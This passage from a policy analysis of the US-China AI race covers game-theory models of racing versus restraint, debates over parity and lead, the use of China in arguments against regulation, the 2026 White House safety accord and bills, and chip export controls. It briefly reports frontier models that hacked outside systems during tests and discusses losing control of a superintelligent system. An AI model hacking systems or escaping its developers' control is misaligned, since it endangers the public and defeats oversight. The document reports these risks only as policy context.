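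A country that accelerates while its rival holds back expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than c, they are in an assurance game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the gain is 2, so a cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 produces an assurance game. In this model, no cost is high enough to make restraint a country's best choice whatever its rival does, because one accelerating country imposes the full cost on both.

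Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. While AGI is far off, the ordinary returns from steady development matter more. If accelerating brings a net gain of 1 point and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, steady development has to yield only 0.11 points more per round than acceleration for both sides to hold back. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield a full point more. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder, unless governments also come to see it as more dangerous. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

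A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how likely disaster has to be before a country would rather not build superintelligence alone. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change the type of game, but it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back, as the −6 in the worked example showed. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning very highly if they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

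Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar pattern from a model in which two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the best AI moves further ahead of that research. When racing is not very dangerous, permanent pacing by both firms is not an equilibrium. At a middle level of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, and at a high level only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. The model is about profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

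They also studied what happens when firms hide new models for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other notices, so at the middle level of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short. This is almost the opposite of the earlier finding that ignorance is safest. The results differ because these firms can watch each other and respond. Governments can too, so the newer result is a better guide to an agreement.

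### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the prisoner's dilemma view. Its title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that, if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

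One danger of racing is war, because a government might attack a rival's data centres if the rival was close to finishing a project that threatened to make nuclear deterrence useless. The racing country could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought they could win themselves. But rivals who think they can win are probably close behind, so victory is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

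Losing control of the AI system is another danger. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Its abilities would have to grow very fast to keep other countries from catching up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the United States won the race and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that winning was meant to protect.

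Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. They assign payoffs of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a joint race and 0 to holding back alone. (Read in the usual way, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended order clear.) At these payoffs, about an 11 percent chance that the rival holds back is enough to justify restraint. That threshold depends on the large gap between 10 and 2, and the payoffs are only illustrative.

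Another of their examples shows why a government that fears superintelligence might still build it. In the example, the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. The United States would prefer an agreement only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. The example leaves out the risk that the American project starts a war. Including that risk would strengthen the case for an agreement.

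The argument is strong against anyone who promises a decisive advantage and ignores what rivals would do to prevent it. It is less convincing as a case that governments will hold back, because a leader can believe in the advantage but not the danger. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, so inspectors could check for one without learning many secrets. That difference is doubtful now that commercial developers such as Zhipu want their next models to train themselves.

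In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, so someone could accept their whole argument and still support some kinds of containment, such as export controls.

### Whether a close race or a wide lead is safer

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones, and many Americans called for a faster race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion. They compare the contest to a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

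At parity, both countries have a serious chance of losing, so a truce is worth more to each of them than racing. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a truce 3. With even odds, racing is worth 0 on average, and both countries prefer the truce. If one country has a 95 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 9 to it and −9 to its rival, so only the rival wants the truce. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint laboratory, which would give both countries powerful AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power.

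The opposing view is that a close race leaves no time for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that his support for export controls and his concern about racing "aren't really opposed", since he worries about the United States and China being equally matched. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it. The formula s = Δ/e supports this view. If enmity is 1, a leader 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8.

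These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib show that equal rivals would both gain from a truce, while the formula describes what equal rivals do without one. Goldstein and Salib accept that a runner should "run like mad" if winning and losing were the only options. Their case therefore depends on a truce being available, and either side could still cheat on a truce it wanted.

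They disagree about whether the first country to cross some threshold wins everything. Goldstein and Salib argue that if each step ahead is worth more than the one before, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least. But if there is a winner-take-all threshold, a tiny advantage is worth most when the rivals are level. An adviser who expects AI to bring gradual gains has more reason to accept the parity argument than one who expects a sudden decisive advantage.

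The case for a wide lead also rests on weak assumptions. In the formula, the leader gains nothing by winning more easily, so it gives up only as much safety as it must. A real leader may instead use its lead to seek a bigger market or more military power. The measures that widen the lead may also increase enmity. If export controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 50 to 44 percent.

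Δ is the gap between the two best teams, even if both are in the same country. Several American companies are competing at the frontier, so their lead over China gives them time for safety only if they stop racing each other.

A trailing country may also behave recklessly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn about a technology over time and can deploy it before they fully understand it. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker, safer one. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

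The trailing state waits if enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and a gap is then safer than a tie. It gambles if enmity is high and its weaker technology has a decent chance of working, and the risk then falls if it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore supports a wide lead only when the rival is too weak or not hostile enough to gamble. China's models are good enough to make it a capable rival, so widening the lead a little could be worse than leaving it unchanged.

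In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one example, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17 percent, but behave more cautiously if it is above 20 percent, so an advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could make disaster more likely overall.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice using both the size of the lead and the cost of losing control of superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. They conclude that racing dominates near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest, but their formulas give more mixed results. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, and gives the cost of losing control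 relative to a safe win worth 1.

| Cost of losing control | Equal rivals | Leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, rival races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, rival races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

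Equal rivals can agree to pause at a lower level of fear, but only if they trust each other. A leader will pause sooner on its own, but its rival joins in only when the danger seems much greater. These thresholds assume, optimistically, that a pause makes AI completely safe, and a smaller safety benefit would change them. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as high, but much of their evidence is Western surveys, statements and institutions from 2023 and 2024, from which we can infer little about Beijing.

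The leader's behaviour also depends on how far safety research has fallen behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may pause and let its rival catch up if safety is close behind, but it races forever if safety is far behind. A lead is therefore most useful for safety if the leader slows down early.

Neither side of the dispute has found a gap that is always safe, but in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues, less enmity never raises the risk, whatever the gap. Stafford and colleagues advise against concluding that outsiders should try to widen or narrow a lead, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a trade in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if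 the gap is within a middle range.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one person with one set of payoffs. But a president may care about the next election, a company about its share price, and a general about Taiwan. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that contests within a country can work against its long-term interests. If Katzke and Futerman are right about concentrated power, a leader could gain from a race that leaves most citizens worse off.

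The models also leave out much of what makes AI useful. Abraham and colleagues combine the rewards of inventing AGI with those of spreading it through an economy, although China may care more about spreading it. They also note that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader's work. Distillation and open-weight models make this more plausible, and a smaller reward for coming first would weaken the case for racing.

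Many models give both sides the same payoffs and beliefs, which is their most serious omission for policy. An adviser should fill in a separate table for each country. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to the United States, because it is ahead, but only 3 to China, with the other numbers as in the original example. The United States always races. China would have kept an agreement, but it races too because it expects the United States to race. American officials might then take China's racing as proof that it could never be trusted. More reassurance from Beijing would not change the result, because racing alone would still be worth more to Washington (5) than joint restraint (4). An agreement would have to make racing alone worth less than 4 to the United States, or joint restraint worth more than 5.

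## How to check which policy options a framing has left out

The race models give each government two choices, to race or to hold back. Real governments have many more, and how they frame the rivalry affects which ones officials think to list. An adviser should therefore check the list for missing options before comparing the ones on it.

1. List the options on the table. Take them from the draft policy, the briefing papers and what ministers have said in public, and note whom each option binds.
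2. Write the list again under the other framing. If possible, ask someone who holds that framing to do it, because people tend to write feeble versions of views they reject.
3. Compare the two lists. Mark the options that appear on only one of them, then look for options that appear on neither.
4. Ask who gains from each omission.

The last step shows whose advice needs a second opinion. It doesn't show that a missing option is a good one or that anyone hid it. If nobody gains from an omission, it is probably an oversight and easy to correct.

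The table applies these steps to seven options for American policy. The middle columns describe typical lists, and individual officials will differ.

| Option | Containment list | Shared-challenge list | Who gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Yes, near the top | Often missing, or something to trade for a joint limit | Chipmakers that sell to China, and Chinese developers |
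| Selling American chips and models widely | Yes, in some versions | Usually missing | Chinese suppliers who want the same customers |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes | Often missing | Thieves, and developers that would have to pay for the security |
| Testing before release | Sometimes, for weapons risks | Yes | Developers in a hurry |
| Incident hotline with Beijing | Often missing | Yes | Almost nobody |
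| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Missing, or for China only | Yes, for both countries | The leading developers and their investors |
| Support for third countries' own AI and testing | Missing, except as a market | Sometimes, once the two powers have agreed | American and Chinese companies that want dependent customers |

The shared-challenge list also has gaps. A joint limit on dangerous models achieves little if a criminal can steal one of the models, so a proposal for joint limits is weaker if it leaves out security.

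It also helps to split any option that leaves open whom it would bind. "Slow down" might mean that the United States slows alone, that both countries slow together, or that the United States slows only for as long as China does. An official who rejects "slow down" with only the first meaning in mind also rejects the other two without considering them.

### One race, two chip policies

Officials who share a framing can still choose opposite policies. Transformer describes how the Biden and Trump administrations both justified their chip policies by citing a race with China, although Biden's mainly restricted sales and Trump's wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible.

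The Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the following month, some senior administration officials grew more concerned about AGI. Three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. If all three are true, denying China chips for even a year or two could decide the contest, and the lost sales hardly matter.

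Several of Trump's advisers rejected the first idea. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, a Chinese company that buys American chips stays dependent on them, while a ban encourages it to help build a Chinese supplier. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, called the controls "misguided".

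The two administrations disagreed about what the winner of the race would get, and when, but neither policy included a limit that would also bind the United States. Their dispute was so fierce that it could be mistaken for a debate over the full range of options.

US policymakers still haven't settled the question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 over the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

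### The race argument against regulation

Technology companies have used the rivalry with China to argue against domestic regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that opponents used the same argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. The argument was especially weak against the data protection law, because China had passed such a law in 2021. The institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) adds that governments were at the same time moving quickly to give large-scale AI more state support.

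The best-known case is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, so the campaign's slogan may not have been decisive.

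OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the document mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The argument supports some of these better than others. For instance, an adviser could agree that American models need copyrighted books to keep up with Chinese ones and still raise the option of making developers pay for them, which developers benefit from leaving out.

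The companies have also spent heavily on politics. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's "competitive edge", and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead". OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies it believes would let China gain "global AI superiority".

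Trump made the argument himself in September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said some guardrails were possible but gave no details.

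When Trump objected that the United States would lose to China, he treated slowing down as something the United States would do alone. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, proposed in television interviews that same weekend that the two countries slow down together. Sacks suggested that the companies calling for a slowdown could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Trump's objection applies to Sacks's proposal but has much less force against Coxon's.

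It is harder to show how much regulation the argument stopped. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But Transformer has leanings, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Also, state legislators in the 2021 experiment showed no more interest in emails about competition than in emails about ethics. Congress has a long record of failing to regulate technology companies anyway, and Superville and Tang note that even narrow attempts have collapsed. The race argument probably made regulation harder to pass mainly by giving people who already opposed it a patriotic reason to object.

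### Sincere concern and the cost of rules

Many people who make the race argument believe it, as Transformer accepts. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, wants "some guardrails" but thinks losing the American edge would threaten national security. Responsible Statecraft, which opposes the argument, quotes a warning that delaying the adoption of AI would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who might have to fight a better-equipped enemy. Someone who expects a war over Taiwan can hold that view without owning shares in an AI company.

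They are also right that rules can reduce a lead, but how much depends on the rule. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. A test that delays every American release by a month cuts the lead to six months, and it stays there if developers keep working while they wait. A rule that slows American development by a fifth cuts the lead by about 2.4 months every year, eliminating it in about three years. This second loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. An opponent of a rule should be able to say whether it would cause a one-time delay or a continuing slowdown.

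Asking who gains can also raise doubts about supporters of regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Ignoring everyone with an interest would leave an adviser few experts to consult, so it is better to hear from companies whose interests conflict, such as Anthropic and Nvidia on chip controls.

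### Safety measures in autumn 2026

The race argument does not always defeat safety measures. On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after President Trump made the argument himself, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their frontier models during training and after release for dangerous abilities and attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

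The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, which included models that hacked outside systems during tests. Those failures seem to have mattered more than any change in how officials saw China. The companies also conceded little that a supporter of containment would object to, because none of the four layers limits how fast they can develop AI.

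On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The boards' reviews are due by the same date, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for that date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

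Binding rules have made less progress. On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Wider negotiations had stalled by that morning (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

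The content of the proposals changed a good deal, however. In June, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards, independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

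By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison below is based on work by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government would control | Limits on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
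| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and the power to block a release | Yes, on growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model's release | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | None directly |

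None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill.

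Some of the politicians behind these efforts use race language. The Republican Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, said it would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Warner argues in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can do so without losing the race to China. So the race argument doesn't rule out regulation, just as it doesn't settle chip policy. It seems to have favoured measures that delay companies only slightly, and speed limits have only just appeared in a draft bill. An American law also has little effect on developers in China, so an adviser should add a conditional version to the list, in which American limits tighten if China adopts matching ones.

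### Chinese safety advocates and third countries

A framing also affects people who had no part in choosing it. A Chinese official who wants stricter safety rules has to explain why China should accept delays while the American government openly seeks dominance. This is the SB 1047 argument with the countries reversed. The participant at the Shanghai conference described this difficulty when complaining about the first line of the American plan. One person's remark is weak evidence of a wider effect, and *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival suggests that Chinese advocates of safety can still speak out.

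Americans who work with their Chinese counterparts can also face political attacks. In spring 2026 Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on a panel about international cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By November Bessent was announcing an agreement with China on keeping humans involved in military decisions. A politically impossible option can become government policy within months, so an adviser should keep it on the list and note why officials rejected it.

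Both framings can leave out the rest of the world, because each describes a contest or a bargain between two powers. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the United Nations, the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The researchers expected the documents to split along geopolitical lines, but found shared priorities such as accountability, data protection and help for workers.

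The methods differ. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that governments can cooperate if they accept different rules that give equivalent protection. He also thinks ASEAN works with Washington, Beijing and Delhi at once as a deliberate strategy, which Western officials mistake for indecision.

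His evidence is more useful for everyday AI than for frontier AI. Almost any government can endorse accountability in a document, and agreement on data protection would not stop a dangerous training run in California or Hangzhou. But a bargain between the two powers could damage third countries' interests. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers trying to build AI outside the rivalry while risking "getting caught in the crossfire". A company in Malaysia, for example, may need both a chip that Washington restricts and a mineral that Beijing restricts.

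An adviser can find these omissions by asking an official from a third country to write another list. It would probably include reliable access to chips and models, a say in any limits, and prompt warnings about dangerous systems. Such warnings could easily be added to an option already under consideration, a hotline between Washington and Beijing. If the hotline connects only those two capitals, Indonesian officials get no warning when an American or Chinese model breaks into an Indonesian hospital's computers, and they can't use it to report the break-in to both governments.

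## How to choose and judge containment measures

A containment measure is meant to deny the rival something it needs, such as chips, access to the best models or confidence that its projects will survive. To judge a measure, an adviser has to find out how it would slow the rival, what the measure depends on, what it has achieved and what its drawbacks are. The best evidence is about export controls, because the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since October 2022.

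### Controls on chips and chipmaking tools

The controls rely on a supply chain with few suppliers. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. The US government also claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It can therefore limit China's compute by restricting a few firms, as long as their home governments cooperate.

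Chhabra called chips and the tools to make them the most important factor Washington can control. China has plenty of the other inputs. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Cheap electricity also helps China make up for weaker chips by running more of them.

Controls on chipmaking tools take effect more slowly than controls on chips, but their effect probably lasts longer. A chip ban hurts the rival as soon as its stocks run low, but the rival can replace the missing chips with its own. A tool ban limits how many it can make. According to Chhabra, Chinese factories without EUV machines struggle to mass-produce 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC was already making at scale in 2018. Older machines that China can still buy, and the foreign engineers who service them, weaken tool controls.

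| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips and many chipmaking tools | Nvidia designed the H800, with slower links between chips, to stay within the limits. |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, and licences for Chinese-owned firms in other countries | Nvidia lost the H800 and designed the much weaker H20. |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide and controls on model weights | The Trump administration dropped it in May without ever enforcing it. |
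| April to July 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, then permission to sell | Beijing discouraged its companies from buying. |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Few chips reached the mainland. |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Chinese companies warned of delays. |

The early rules led to a contest between regulators and chip designers. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes how the 2023 update changed the performance limits and required exporters to give notice of chips just below them. The Diffusion Rule addressed a different gap, the resale of chips through third countries. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule offered large supplies of chips to places that accepted security conditions. Industry and several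 allies objected to sorting friendly countries into tiers.

The United States reversed its earlier approach with the H200, a chip with more than six times the processing power of the H20. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse sales of the chip to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, capped shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Washington charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

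In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Days earlier, Feng (2026) had reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of training compute, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. By then about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in.

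Those chips have about as much processing power as 600,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick for compute. Beijing was keeping them from its own companies, apparently to protect Chinese chipmakers. China's push for self-sufficiency continued even when Washington offered chips, which complicates the critics' claim that the controls drive it. Beijing is also refusing the dependence that advocates of selling hope to maintain. After four years of American reversals, it has good reason to doubt that any offer will last.

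### Limits on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. In its May guidance, BIS (2026) had confirmed that the licence requirement covered Chinese-owned firms wherever they were. But the requirement did not stop a Malaysian firm from buying chips and renting them to a Chinese customer.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold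 is around 760 H100s. That is a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, which had 2,048 H800s, chips with the same score as the H100.

The rule counts linked data centres together, and it covers an operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule, although the list of five countries revives part of the Diffusion Rule's logic.

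This measure depends on data centres finding out who their customers really are. A chain of resellers can hide a Chinese company, and a "knowledge" standard gives a careless operator little reason to check carefully. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

The first effects were quick. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent expects a future model to take longer and that Alibaba may scale back its data centre plans. They cite an estimate that foreign data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI compute. Losing that share would set the firms' compute back about six months if it doubles every year, or about four months if it triples. The loss would grow with time, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented capacity to rise from the equivalent of one million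 H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Models may be delayed by less than compute is, since companies can cut other uses first.

The rule will probably also change who does the work in China. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger rivals. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), Chinese laboratories may also train models at home and use foreign data centres only to run them. Foreign governments would then see less of the training, which is the part they most need to watch.

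### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest recent case for controls. It describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to transform economies. In one, Washington has closed China's routes to American chips and models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, those routes remain open and Chinese models are nearly level. Anthropic argues that a compute lead grows because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods. As evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful about safety, it cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

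Because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, its figures need a second source.

| Anthropic's figure | Other estimates | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei will produce 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. | Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations published the same figures in December 2025. | Plausible for Huawei's output, but McGuire also supports controls. |
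| America could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. | Epoch AI's 2025 data on known large clusters put about 75 percent of capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China, or five to one. | Eleven assumes tighter controls, and Epoch AI's data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters. |
| A lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible". | Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023. | It would take roughly two or three times the usual lead. |

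The Huawei figure is easy to misuse because it compares what two companies make, while a Chinese laboratory cares about all the compute it can get, including Nvidia chips bought earlier, smuggled in or rented abroad. Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an estimate in Kok and colleagues. In earlier testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American production was likely a hundred times as large. Multiplied together, those numbers would put Chinese output at a quarter of one percent of American output, far below 4 percent.

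By every estimate, China is well behind in making chips. The 12-to-24-month lead is much less certain, because it depends on several measures working at once and on Chinese laboratories not finding new ways around them.

### DeepSeek and smuggled chips

DeepSeek's progress is the best-known evidence against the controls. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, and built r1 on top of that model. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The model is therefore weak evidence of how a laboratory would cope without American chips, although many people concluded that Chinese engineers had learned from scarcity to do without the best chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

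Efficiency and compute also complement each other. A method that halves the cost of training lets a company with ten times the chips train an even larger model, if it also learns the method. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could use them.

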